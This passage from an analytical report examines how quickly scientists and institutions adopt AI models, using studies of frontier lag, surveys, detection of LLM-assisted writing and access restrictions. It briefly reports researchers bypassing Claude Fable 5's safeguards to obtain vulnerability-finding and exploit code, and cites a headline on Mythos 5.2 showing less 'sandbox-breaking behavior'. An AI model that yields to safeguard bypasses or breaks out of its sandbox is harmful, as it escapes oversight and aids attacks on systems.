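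The task list and the hours would have to stay fixed from year to year. SciNet's public release had 302 subfields in March 2026, and the version Anthropic used a few months later had 318. If the list keeps changing, a rise in the overhang might come only from new entries. Epoch AI, a research institute, has proposed a common task list for AI research and development, partly so that surveys, usage logs and companies' reports can use the same vocabulary. Science as a whole needs a common list too. The organisers could then repeat the trials whenever a much stronger model comes out, and update the usage figures every few months.

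Finally, for tasks with a large gap, the organisers should ask scientists why they don't use AI more. Some will lack access to a good model or will have found AI's work poor. Others may say the extra analyses would only have to wait for an experiment, or that they enjoy the work and want to keep doing it themselves.

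## How far published research trails the newest models

Each usage log covers a few recent months and one company's products. Published papers offer a longer record, because journals expect scientists to name any model that a result depends on. Frontier lag is the gap between the models used in published research and the best models available at the time.

An old model usually does more harm in a paper that tests AI than in one that uses it as a tool, so the two kinds of paper need separate treatment. A ten-year-old image classifier may be a good choice for a biologist counting cells, if it counts them accurately. But a doctor who tests a two-year-old chatbot and reports that AI can't interpret heart traces may lead a hospital to reject a newer model that can.

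### Papers that use AI as a tool

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines foundation models in the scientific literature up to 2024, covering 1,629 models and 522,248 papers that cite them. Foundation models are large pretrained models that scientists can reuse or adapt for many tasks. Many do not work with text, including AlphaFold 2 and networks that classify images.

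Many papers mention GPT-4 only in their introductions, so citing a model doesn't always mean using it. The researchers therefore used a language model to classify each of 1.4 million citations, based on the citation and the surrounding sentences, by whether the paper mentioned the cited model as background, used it unchanged or retrained it on new data. They counted only the last two as adoption.

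Even a good classifier overstates adoption if its errors aren't corrected. This one mistook about 4.6% of background mentions for adoption. A paper that mentions a model ten times as background would then have a 38% chance of at least one such error, which is enough to count it as an adopter. The researchers checked samples by hand to estimate how many papers were misclassified, then lowered their totals accordingly. Over five years, a simple count of citing papers would have overstated adoption by 160%, and the uncorrected classifier by 22%.

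After these corrections, 1.5% of papers in 2024 had adopted a foundation model, up from 0.06% in 2016. The share ranged from 38% in linguistics to 0.5% in physics, with computer science at 19%. This figure measures how often a model is part of the published method. Far more scientists say in surveys that they use AI, but those who ask ChatGPT to tidy a paragraph seldom cite it.

When these papers were published, the average age of the models in them ranged from 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry to 6.0 years in physics. The most common model in physics, engineering and medicine was ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015.

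The models scientists adopted also became smaller relative to those developers were building, as measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). In 2015, the mean adopted model was 5.4 times larger than the mean model being built. By 2024, the mean model being built was 6.9 times larger than the mean adopted model. The ratio of built to adopted model size therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years.

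Part of this reversal comes from a change in what developers build. About half of the 1,629 models are language models, which tend to be large, whereas vision models, which are usually smaller, account for 62% of scientific use. A pathologist who classifies tissue images has no reason to switch to a bigger model just because developers now build more language models. Comparing models of the same type would better measure how far scientists have fallen behind.

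Trišović and colleagues suspect that small models are holding science back. After allowing for field and year, papers since 2020 that used a model ten times larger have appeared in journals with an impact factor 0.9 points higher and have received 1.2 times as many citations. But a wealthy laboratory can afford both large models and the experiments that prestigious journals tend to publish, so the larger model may have contributed little to these differences.

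### How soon the use of a model peaks

Scientists who rely on old models may simply be slow to switch. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models released between 2019 and 2023 through 108,514 papers that cite them. A classifier separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one, and found about 22,500 that did use one. A paper counted only if the model helped produce its results, for example by classifying documents or extracting data, and not if it only helped with writing or brainstorming.

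Trišović divided each model's yearly number of papers by the number in its best year, to put popular and obscure models on the same scale, then fitted a curve to each model's record to find its time to peak, the number of years from its release to its greatest use. The table instead shows the peak of a single curve fitted to all the models released in the same year. I added the last column, which gives the midpoint of the period for which there are data.

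| Release year | Time to peak (years) | Years of data | Middle of that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 2020 | 3.4 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 2021 | 2.9 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

With each later release year, individual models took 27% less time to reach peak use and spent 23% less time above half that peak.

However, every peak in the table lies close to the middle of its period, and the periods get shorter for newer models because the data stop in 2025. If each model's curve peaked halfway through its period, time to peak would appear to fall by about 19% per release year, even if scientists had not changed their habits.

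Missing papers could have a similar effect. Both studies rely on Semantic Scholar, a database that adds papers late. In the earlier study, it held fewer papers from 2024 than from 2023 because of this delay. If it was also missing papers from 2025 when Trišović used it in February 2026, the use of models would seem to fall that year even if it was still growing. This would affect the newest models most, because 2025 makes up so much of their record.

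Trišović warns that the results for 2023 rest on only three annual data points, and tests whether the trend holds without the newest models. Among models with at least four years of data, time to peak still falls by about 18% per release year. But newer models in that group have also been observed for less time, which alone could produce a fall of roughly 16%. Scientists may well be changing models faster, since new ones come out more often, but 27% per release year is probably too high an estimate.

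### Papers that test AI

*Frontier Lag*, by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, covers papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other applied fields. To qualify, a paper had to test a named model on a task and report a numerical result. A language model screened the titles and abstracts of 112,303 candidates and selected 18,574, and the two researchers checked a sample of its decisions.

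Each tested model's score comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best public model on the day of the test minus the score of the best model in the paper. This rule is generous, because a paper that tests five old models and the best public model has a gap of zero. About 17% of papers tested the best public model.

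Across the 12,668 papers with a score, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication.

The size of the gap depends heavily on guessed test dates, because only 18% of the papers with full text available reported when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points.

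In the 746 scored papers that state their test date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The best public model gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so these papers were typically three to four months behind, compared with ten months for the headline figure.

Researchers who record the test date may take more care to test a current model, so the smaller figure may not apply to those who don't. Papers with accessible full text were also more likely to date from 2023 and 2024, when gaps were smaller. But it is equally possible that most undated tests took place about a year before publication and also used fairly recent models. The growth in the gap is more certain than its size because it appeared under every assumption about dates, although the slowest estimate was only 1.83 points a year.

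Papers on scientific reasoning had a median gap of 3.09 points, which is below the overall median and the smallest of the five main fields. Education had the largest, at 12.63.

Someone who reads a paper is further behind the newest models than the researcher who ran the test. Gringras and Salahshoor find a median gap of 14.84 points when they treat undated tests as having taken place on the day of publication. A team can therefore choose the best model available, work at a normal pace and still publish a result about an outdated system.

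### Medical trials and older models

This delay matters most in medicine, because doctors rely on slow, careful trials. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found 11,628 records on language models in the medical database PubMed. It measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a paper's title or abstract to the paper's publication. The average rose from four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026.

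This study does less than the others to distinguish papers that use a model from papers that only mention it. Its software searches for model names, so it counts a review that discusses GPT-4 the same way as an experiment that tests it. Reviews also tended to name older models than most experiments did.

Researchers moved to newer models, but too slowly to stop the delay from growing. If they had kept studying the 2023 mix of model families, the delay would have grown to almost 33 months. Switching to newer models prevented 56% of that growth.

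The median randomised trial named a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the choice of model explains this gap better than the length of trials. They found that 62% of the trials studied a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other studies.

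That last comparison was almost certain to come out as it did, because the researchers credit each paper with the newest version of its model family available at publication. A trial that tested an early version of GPT-4 and took two years to appear would count as having tested the latest version, so the delay would disappear from the data. The group also included only 22 trials. Trial length may therefore still matter a great deal.

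### How outdated tests mislead institutions

Suppose a hospital committee is deciding whether doctors may use AI to help with diagnosis, and it reads in the abstract of a new paper that language models perform poorly. According to the methods section, the researchers tested a small, cheap model with its reasoning turned off and no access to medical references. The finding may be correct for that model, but it is weak evidence about the one the hospital would buy.

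Abstracts often leave out this kind of detail. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general, and that the odds of an abstract doing so rose by 23% with each year of publication. Among papers that tested a model capable of reasoning, only 2.2% reported in the abstract whether reasoning was turned on, and only 21% reported it in the full text.

A modest improvement in a model can make it worth using. In the earlier example of a ten-hour task, a model that succeeded a quarter of the time wasn't worth using, but one that succeeded three-quarters of the time was. A laboratory that avoids AI because of a test of the weaker model would be relying on a conclusion that was right when the test took place but out of date by the time the laboratory read the paper. If its scientists never try the newer model, the outdated test has added to the overhang.

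Outdated tests can also make AI look safer than it is. A newer model may fail in different ways, so a hospital that trained its staff to catch the old model's mistakes would have to check whether they can catch the new one's. Newer models also don't improve at everything, as GPT-5.4's weaker reviews of scientific papers showed.

Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions tested older models than papers with positive ones. They didn't repeat any of the tests, so we don't know how many conclusions would no longer hold with a current model. A large gap between the tested model and the newest ones is a reason to rerun a test before relying on its result, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

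Repeating a test is easier if the researchers plan for it. They can keep the questions, the scoring rules and the answers from human experts, and replace only the model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend designing trials so that the model can be replaced. This would work well for a set of diagnostic questions, but it would be harder in a trial with patients, because changing the model halfway through would mean that some patients received a different treatment.

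Strong evidence on AI as a research assistant is also scarce. Of 1,390 records from the medical literature about AI support for scientific research, Bin Tareaf and colleagues classed only seven as trials or observational studies. Some of those seven may concern models that universities can no longer buy.

### Why the gap can grow while adoption speeds up

If scientists are changing models faster, it seems odd that the models they test are falling further behind. But the gap in capability depends on the speed of the frontier as well as on the delay:

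gap ≈ delay × speed of the frontier

Suppose researchers are two years behind and the best models gain 10 points a year, so the gap is 20 points. If the delay falls by 27%, to 1.46 years, and the models keep improving at the same rate, the gap shrinks to 14.6 points. If the models instead improve by 13.7 points a year, the gap is still 20 points. Since 1/0.73 is about 1.37, the gap grows whenever the rate of improvement rises by more than 37% over the same period.

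| Yearly change in the frontier's speed | Gap if delay falls 27% a year | Gap if delay falls 18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Falls 27% | Falls 18% |
| Rises 20% | Falls 12% | Falls 2% |
| Rises 37% | No change | Rises 12% |
| Doubles | Rises 46% | Rises 64% |

Adoption can therefore speed up while the gap grows, but that probably isn't what happened in the papers that test AI. At the frontier's average speed of 12.5 points a year, a gap that grows by 4 points a year means the delay is growing by about four months a year. If the delay had stayed at ten months, the frontier would have had to accelerate from about 5 to about 20 points a year between early 2023 and early 2026 to produce the same growth in the gap.

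The medical figures also suggest that the delay has grown. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured it in months, without using ECI, and also found an increase of about four months a year. The two studies probably share many medical papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate. Still, neither result fits easily with a delay that is falling by a quarter every year.

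A more likely explanation is that time to peak reveals little about researchers who don't switch to newer models. If half of all papers always tested a six-month-old model while the other half kept testing the 2022 version of ChatGPT, each new model would reach its peak quickly, but the average age of the tested models would rise by six months every year.

Many researchers stay with old models. About 9% of the 2025 papers covered by *Frontier Lag* tested nothing better than GPT-3.5. In early 2026, the two most commonly tested models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-4, from 2023. Among papers from 2025 and 2026 that tested only GPT-3.5 or older models, the median gap was 29 points.

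An institution that wants to reduce its lag should therefore focus most on researchers who still test old models. Persuading someone to stop testing GPT-3.5 could reduce that person's gap by almost 30 points, while giving enthusiasts a new model a month earlier would reduce theirs by about one point at the frontier's average rate of progress.

### What the publication record misses

Citations are a poor way to track scientists' use of the newest commercial models. Trišović and colleagues trace each model through the paper that introduced it, but companies announce many models in blog posts instead. The 62 models in Trišović's later study include GPT-4 but no version of Claude or Gemini. The count therefore misses scientists who use Claude or Gemini, which makes science look further behind than it is.

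Some use of models is never cited. A physicist who asks Claude to write a simulation may cite only the finished code, even though the paper couldn't exist without Claude. Researchers also stop citing tools that have become routine, especially when a model is built into a standard software package. Trišović notes that this would make older models seem to fall out of use earlier than they really do. If so, the time models stay in use could be declining more steeply than the study found, which would partly offset the effect of the shorter periods of data.

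The classifier needs the text around each citation, which the researchers can't get for closed-access papers. Trišović and colleagues compensate by giving more weight to the papers they can read. If 1,000 papers cite a model in a given year and 250 are readable, each of the 250 counts as four. This works if scientists who publish behind paywalls use models in the same way as those who don't. If drug companies, for example, use newer models and publish less openly, the estimates will miss some of the most advanced use.

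The time it takes to finish and publish research also makes scientists look slower to adopt new models than they are. A model that is three years old when a paper appears may have been one year old when the project began. The researcher could have switched to a newer model halfway through, but would then have had to repeat the early analyses.

Both studies of adoption are also too early to show the effect of the latest tools. The first ends in 2024. The second runs to 2025 but includes only models with at least three years of recorded use, so it leaves out reasoning models. If scientists began to delegate whole analyses to coding agents in 2026, most of the resulting papers haven't been published yet.

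### When an older model is the right choice

The newest general model is often the wrong tool for research. AlphaFold 2 accounted for 56% of foundation-model adoption in chemistry and 41% in biology because it predicts the shapes of proteins, and a chatbot can't replace it for that task. ECI can't measure this advantage because it scores models on general benchmarks, so AlphaFold 2 may be far behind the frontier in general ability and still be the right model for a chemist's work.

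Small models suit large, repetitive jobs. A laboratory with ten million microscope images can train a small classifier on its own examples and run it cheaply on its own computers. Once the classifier is accurate enough for the study, a more capable model adds cost without changing the conclusion. Retraining usually requires a model's weights, the file of trained parameters. Anyone could download the weights of 78% of the models that scientists had adopted since 2019. Scientists customised open models in 40% of cases and closed models in 18%.

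Reproducibility is another good reason to keep an older model, because other scientists can repeat an analysis exactly only if they can run the same version. A laboratory can store an open model's weights next to its data and use them indefinitely, but the company that runs a closed model can change or withdraw it. Trišović cites research that found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed within three months.

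Consistent measurement matters most in studies that run for years. Suppose a political scientist uses a model to measure how hostile newspaper articles are, and replaces it in the fifth year. If the new model tends to rate the same articles as more hostile, newspapers will seem to have suddenly become more hostile. The researcher can avoid this by keeping the old model throughout the study, or by running both models on the same articles and adjusting for the difference.

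None of this justifies testing an old commercial chatbot without recording its version. The results don't show what current AI can do, and without the version they don't show exactly what AI could do at the time. Among the records of medical papers that named a model, only half of the randomised trials gave the version or similar details in the title or abstract. Some of the others may give them in the full text, but someone reading only the abstract can't tell which system the trial evaluated.

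Scientists who want both stability and the abilities of newer models can run the main analysis on an archived open model and repeat a random sample with the best model available. If the answers agree, the older model is probably good enough. If they disagree, an expert should check those cases, because the newer model may also be wrong.

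## How quickly scientists and their institutions take up AI

Most papers written with the coding agents of 2026 have not been published yet, so the quickest way to measure recent uptake is to survey scientists. The most useful surveys ask the same question each year, so differences in wording cannot explain a change in the answers.

### Repeated surveys

Two large publishers surveyed researchers about AI in both 2024 and 2025. Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) covers 2,430 people, and *Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers* (2025) covers more than 3,200 in 113 countries.

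| Survey | Question | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiley | Any use of AI tools | 57% | 84% |
| Wiley | Use for research and publication tasks | 45% | 62% |
| Elsevier | Use of AI tools at work | 37% | 58% |

The reported increases in AI use are more reliable than the reported levels. In 2025, the publishers' figures for general use differed by 26 percentage points, probably because the publishers asked different people different questions. Some of the growth was outside research. The share of Wiley's respondents who used AI but not for research or publication rose from 12% to 22%.

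The share of researchers using a tool grows more slowly as it approaches 100%, so it helps to track the ratio of users to non-users. For research and publication tasks, that ratio doubled in about a year, from 0.8 to 1.6. If it doubled again by August 2026, about 77% of researchers would now use AI for these tasks. The two surveys suggest that uptake takes a few years rather than decades, but they are too few to establish a trend.

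Enthusiasm for AI fell as use grew. In 2024, respondents to Wiley's survey thought AI outperformed people on more than half of the use cases listed. A year later, they thought so for less than a third, and the share who worried about errors and fabrications had risen from 51% to 64%. Models improved over that year, so experience probably corrected inflated hopes, as sceptics about benchmarks would expect. People who took up AI in 2025 may also have been harder to please than the enthusiasts who started earlier.

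Surveys from 2026 measure how often researchers use AI, so their results can't be added to the table. In Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), nearly half of 10,480 researchers reported frequent use for gathering information and editing. The figure was about 48% among those with less than three years' experience and 34% among those with 20 years or more. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues use AI every day. Library Learning Space (2026) reports daily use by 58% of more than 400 professionals, but Research Solutions, which sells research software, ran that survey.

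### Traces of AI in scientific writing

Some scientists don't admit to using AI, but researchers can check for it in their writing because language models favour certain words. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) counted how often 379 of these words appeared in 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. The words include "delves" and ordinary words such as "these" and "potential". The researchers used the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how often each word would have appeared without AI.

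Let p be the predicted share of abstracts that contain a word and q the actual share. If AI helped with a share β of abstracts, and a share m of those contain the word, then

q = (1 − β)p + βm.

Nobody can observe m directly, but it is at most 1, so β must be at least (q − p)/(1 − p). For "these" in December 2025, p was 33% and q was 50%, so AI had helped with at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts. A single word gives a weak bound because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it, so the researchers searched for any word from a large set. Nearly every AI-assisted abstract should contain at least one of these words, which brings m close to 1 and the bound close to the true share.

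Kobak and other colleagues had earlier used the simpler gap, q − p, and concluded that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. That gap understates the share because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained the words anyway. The new method gives 31% for the same year.

| Share with signs of AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
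| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

Full papers show higher rates of AI use because one AI-edited passage is enough for a paper to count. They also have several authors. If five authors each had an independent one-in-four chance of using AI, about 76% of their papers would contain some AI-assisted text. Co-authors influence one another, and usually only one or two do most of the writing, but the share of papers with traces of AI can still be much higher than the share of scientists who use AI to write.

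Estimates of the level of AI use depend on the method and on which words are chosen as markers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found noticeably less excess vocabulary in abstracts than some earlier studies had. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used the older method and estimated 15.3% for engineering abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. These figures are about half the biomedical ones but grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 1.8 compared with 1.7, so the speed of uptake is more certain than its level.

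The estimates also measure help with English as much as help with science. In 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 85% of papers from South Korea and 28% of those from Britain. A Korean biologist who uses AI only to translate a paper into English will leave traces of it, but the estimates may miss a British biologist who uses AI for all the analysis and none of the writing.

AI has also changed the abstracts that Korean researchers write in Korean, so translation can't explain all of its use. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applied the estimator of Holzwarth and colleagues to these abstracts and got 41.9% for 2025 and 72.1% for 2026. The English abstracts of the same articles had changed a year earlier. Researchers may have first used AI for help with English and later used it for Korean too.

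All these figures depend on the assumption that, without AI, scientists' vocabulary would have followed its old trend. Some people now pick up the words that models use most noticeably, and others deliberately avoid them. Predictions based on the old trend become less reliable with each further year.

### Social scientists and coding agents

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) comes closer than the surveys or word counts to showing how much of their work scientists hand over to AI. The company surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, about a year after it first released Claude Code. Of the respondents, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week.

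The two figures have different thresholds, since the 81% includes anyone who tried ChatGPT even once in 2023. The gap between regular use of chatbots and regular use of agents must be smaller than these figures suggest. The question about agents also covered only command-line tools, so people who used agents only through desktop apps weren't counted. On the other hand, Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered access to its expensive Max plan, which probably attracted people who were already curious about AI.

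Figures from public code suggest that this last bias may be large. Of the respondents who used agents, 86% reported using Claude Code, the most popular one. That is about 17% of all respondents, but only 2.1% of scientists on GitHub had published changes made with it. As an estimate for scientists in general, 2.1% is too low because many never publish their code, but 17% is probably too high.

Use of agents varied much more between groups than use of AI as a whole:

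- 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists used agents, compared with 6% in public health, 6% in communication and 4% in education.
- Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them, more than twice the rate among tenured professors.
- Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use them as those with typically female names. The difference remained within the same discipline and career stage.
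- Researchers at the top 25 universities were 40% more likely to use them than those elsewhere.

The gender gap was slightly larger among people who had already tried AI for research, so getting more women to try a chatbot would not close it. The survey doesn't explain the gap, but Anthropic could ask the same respondents what stopped them from moving on to agents.

Many of the scientists without agents were close to using one. Among those who used other AI tools, 77% had asked AI to write code. They then had to run the code themselves, paste any error message back into the chat and try again, all of which an agent can do alone. Learning to use an agent may take an afternoon, but these researchers also need permission to let it read and change files on a computer that holds research data.

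Researchers who used agents had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than colleagues in the same field and career stage, but had not submitted more papers to journals. They may have been more productive before they started using agents. Anthropic has begun an experiment that gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code, which should help show whether agents themselves increase output.

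### Licences and personal accounts

A scientist can open a personal AI account in minutes, but a university has to find the money, negotiate a contract and decide which data staff may put into the system. The decision about data matters because laboratories hold patients' records, unpublished results and commercial partners' material. Depending on the settings, a consumer account may let the AI company train its models on whatever a user types.

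OpenAI released ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT with stronger data protection for universities, in May 2024. In September 2025, the University of Oxford announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu to all staff and students, becoming the first British university to do so. The announcement came 16 months after the release of ChatGPT Edu and almost three years after that of ChatGPT.

Many scientists use AI without waiting for their institutions to provide it. In 2025, 84% of respondents to Wiley's survey used AI, but only 40% said their organisation provided AI tools, so at least 44% used AI without a tool from their organisation. This fits with the widespread use of personal accounts in Sapio Sciences' survey and with Springer Nature's finding that few institutions pay for researchers' main AI tool.

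Researchers may keep using free AI tools even after their employer buys a licence. In Wiley's survey, 48% of researchers had access to a paid tool and 70% used a free one, so at least 18% used a free tool despite having access to a paid one. Some may prefer the free product, and others may not know what the paid one can do. In Elsevier's survey, only 27% of respondents thought they had adequate training in AI, and 32% thought their institution governed it well.

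Official approval dates can be misleading because some staff already use AI through personal accounts. If half the staff do so, a late approval delays research less than the date suggests. But until approval, the institution has less control over its data, and staff who follow the rules fall behind those who don't. An outright ban would probably make both problems worse unless the institution also offered an approved tool.

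### Rules at journals and funding agencies

Journals can approve AI faster than universities because they only have to write a rule. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, the *Science* family of journals banned text written by AI. In November 2023, just under a year after ChatGPT's release, it began allowing such text if authors disclosed how they had produced it.

Authors seldom follow journals' rules on disclosing AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) describes a Peking University study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. About 70% of journals had clear rules, but authors disclosed using AI to write in only 76 papers, or 0.1%. Among papers where the researchers suspected AI use, one in 40 included a disclosure. The disclosure rate rose over time but reached only 0.43% in early 2025.

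The researchers suggest that authors fear stigma. Some authors may also have had nothing to declare, because certain publishers exempt simple copy-editing. Either way, journals can't use these declarations to learn how their authors work. If journals asked authors which analyses AI had carried out, and not about polishing, the declarations would be more useful and carry less stigma.

Funding agencies took longer to write rules for applicants. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI in June 2023, because a reviewer who uploads a proposal to a chatbot breaks confidentiality. In July 2025, it announced that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be applicants' original ideas. After one lead scientist submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, the NIH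 also limited each lead scientist to six a year from 25 September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

The limit is easier to enforce than the rule about originality, because the NIH can count applications but can't reliably tell who wrote them. But the limit stops only extreme cases. A scientist who used to write two applications a year can use AI to write six without exceeding the limit.

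Rules on reviewers' use of AI are no easier to enforce. According to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), more than half of about 1,600 researchers surveyed by the publisher Frontiers had used AI for peer review, up from 24% in 2024.

### Free plans and national programmes

AI companies have begun to pay for some of the access that universities don't provide. Anthropic has given free credits to selected research projects since May 2025. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 funders, institutions and research groups that joined the scheme as partners, and a project can receive up to $50,000 in credits.

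On 29 July 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free access to its best models. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), more than 13,000 people applied in less than two weeks. Each could bring four collaborators, so OpenAI held a lottery because up to 65,000 people wanted the 10,000 places available. NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* (2026) reports that about 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by mid-November.

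This demand is good evidence that cost or access was holding some scientists back. The total number who want a place is unknown, because people who already pay for an account or don't want one had little reason to apply.

OpenAI has since raised its target to 200,000 people. Its *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announces 50,000 new grants, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators. The new grants are for a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month. The pilot's plan was roughly equivalent to ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). At list prices, a year of the pilot plan for 20,000 researchers is worth $48 million, and a year of Plus for 150,000 people is worth $36 million, so OpenAI can reach over seven times as many people at a lower total price. Plus is probably enough for most scientists, whose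 use of AI is modest, but those who run agents for hours may soon reach its limits.

The plans also favour senior staff. OpenAI accepts applications from faculty and postdocs who have written a qualifying paper in the last three years. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a discounted plan that only heads of laboratories can qualify for. Both plans let successful applicants add colleagues, but a doctoral student whose supervisor isn't interested in AI can't apply alone. In Anthropic's survey, doctoral students and postdocs were the most likely to use agents. A quota for students would direct more of the free access to people who are ready to make full use of it.

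Governments have moved at a similar pace. On 24 November 2025, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a US programme to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models in one platform. The order gave the Department of Energy 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to seek a first demonstration on at least one scientific problem. Even if it succeeded, one demonstration would be far short of routine access for thousands of scientists. The programme also depends on private companies for some of its models. Goel's *OpenAI to provide free ChatGPT access to researchers* lists the mission among the projects OpenAI supports from a fund of more than $250 million for outside research.

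The table collects the delays for which both dates are known.

| Step | Starting point | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| *Science* journals allow AI-written text | ChatGPT's release | Just under 12 months |
| Oxford offers ChatGPT to all staff and students | ChatGPT Edu's release | 16 months |
| NIH limits the number of applications | ChatGPT's release | 34 months |
| US government orders the Genesis Mission | ChatGPT's release | 36 months |
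| OpenAI launches its free academic plan | ChatGPT's release | 44 months |

These cases can't be used to estimate a typical delay, because most of the institutions are early adopters and those that have not yet acted are missing. The slowest steps here required somebody to coordinate many organisations or to pay. Later models may spread faster, because a university that has signed a contract can often offer the next version the day it comes out.

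### Human review in drug companies

Drug companies have tools and money, but a person must still check what AI drafts before it goes to a regulator. A trial at the biotechnology company Enveda suggests AI could shorten that step. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* reports that Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven more. Manual checking time fell from over 25 hours to under three.

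If all seven extra problems were real, the human reviewers had caught 11 of at least 18, or at most about 61%. Requiring human review doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find every mistake. But the test was too small to show that Claude rarely misses problems. A system that missed one problem in five would still have a 9% chance of finding all 11.

A company could plant a few hundred known errors in old documents and compare how many are found by people alone, by AI alone, and by people who check what AI flags. If people checking AI's flags found the most, the company could keep a person responsible for each document without asking anybody to read every page unaided. It would also have evidence to show a regulator. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to keep the slower rule that people read every page themselves, because a mistake in manufacturing could reach patients.

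### Restrictions on the most capable models

Even an institution that moves quickly can't use a model that its developer or a government restricts. Life scientists faced this problem through most of the second half of 2026.

Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names. Anybody can use Claude Fable, but smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests and pass risky ones to a weaker model. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards, and only approved organisations can use it. Anthropic released version 5 of both on 9 June, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost every question about biology.

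Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models. According to the technology news site DIGIT, Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that other companies' models could find the same vulnerability. The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. Researchers in fields such as economics and astronomy lost the use of Fable 5 for that time, but biologists lost very little because it already wouldn't answer most biology questions.

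| Date in 2026 | Days since release | Access for biologists |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 0 | Fable 5 blocks almost all biology questions |
| 7 August | 59 | Fable 5 answers everyday health and study questions, but not professional research |
| 27 August | 79 | First life scientists have joined an access programme for Mythos |
| 9 November | 153 | Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, but biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

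Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August update reduced blocked biology requests by about 85%. This helped patients, students and doctors far more than researchers, because virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed off limits. Blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. The number of blocks is therefore a poor guide to researchers' access.

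By December 2026, the export controls on the two withdrawn models had ended and newer versions had replaced both. Fable 5.2 is on general sale. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that vetted organisations can use it. Between the release of Fable 5 and this wider access, most biologists went about five months without full use of Anthropic's strongest models.

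That time doesn't count as overhang, because the ability wasn't available to them. The fair comparison for an ordinary biology laboratory's use of AI is with Claude Opus, the next model down, which researchers in biology and chemistry could use throughout. An observer who used Mythos's test scores instead would see a large gap and might wrongly blame the biologists for it.

The comparison with Opus also gives a better idea of how much the restrictions slowed biologists, who could still use Opus while they waited for Mythos. Opus 5 led the tests of changes to laboratory protocols in *BenchBench-Protocol*. If Mythos would have raised a laboratory's yearly output by 5% compared with Opus, a five-month wait reduced its output for the year by about 2%. The loss would be larger for a laboratory with a problem that only Mythos could solve.

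### Whether richer institutions benefit more

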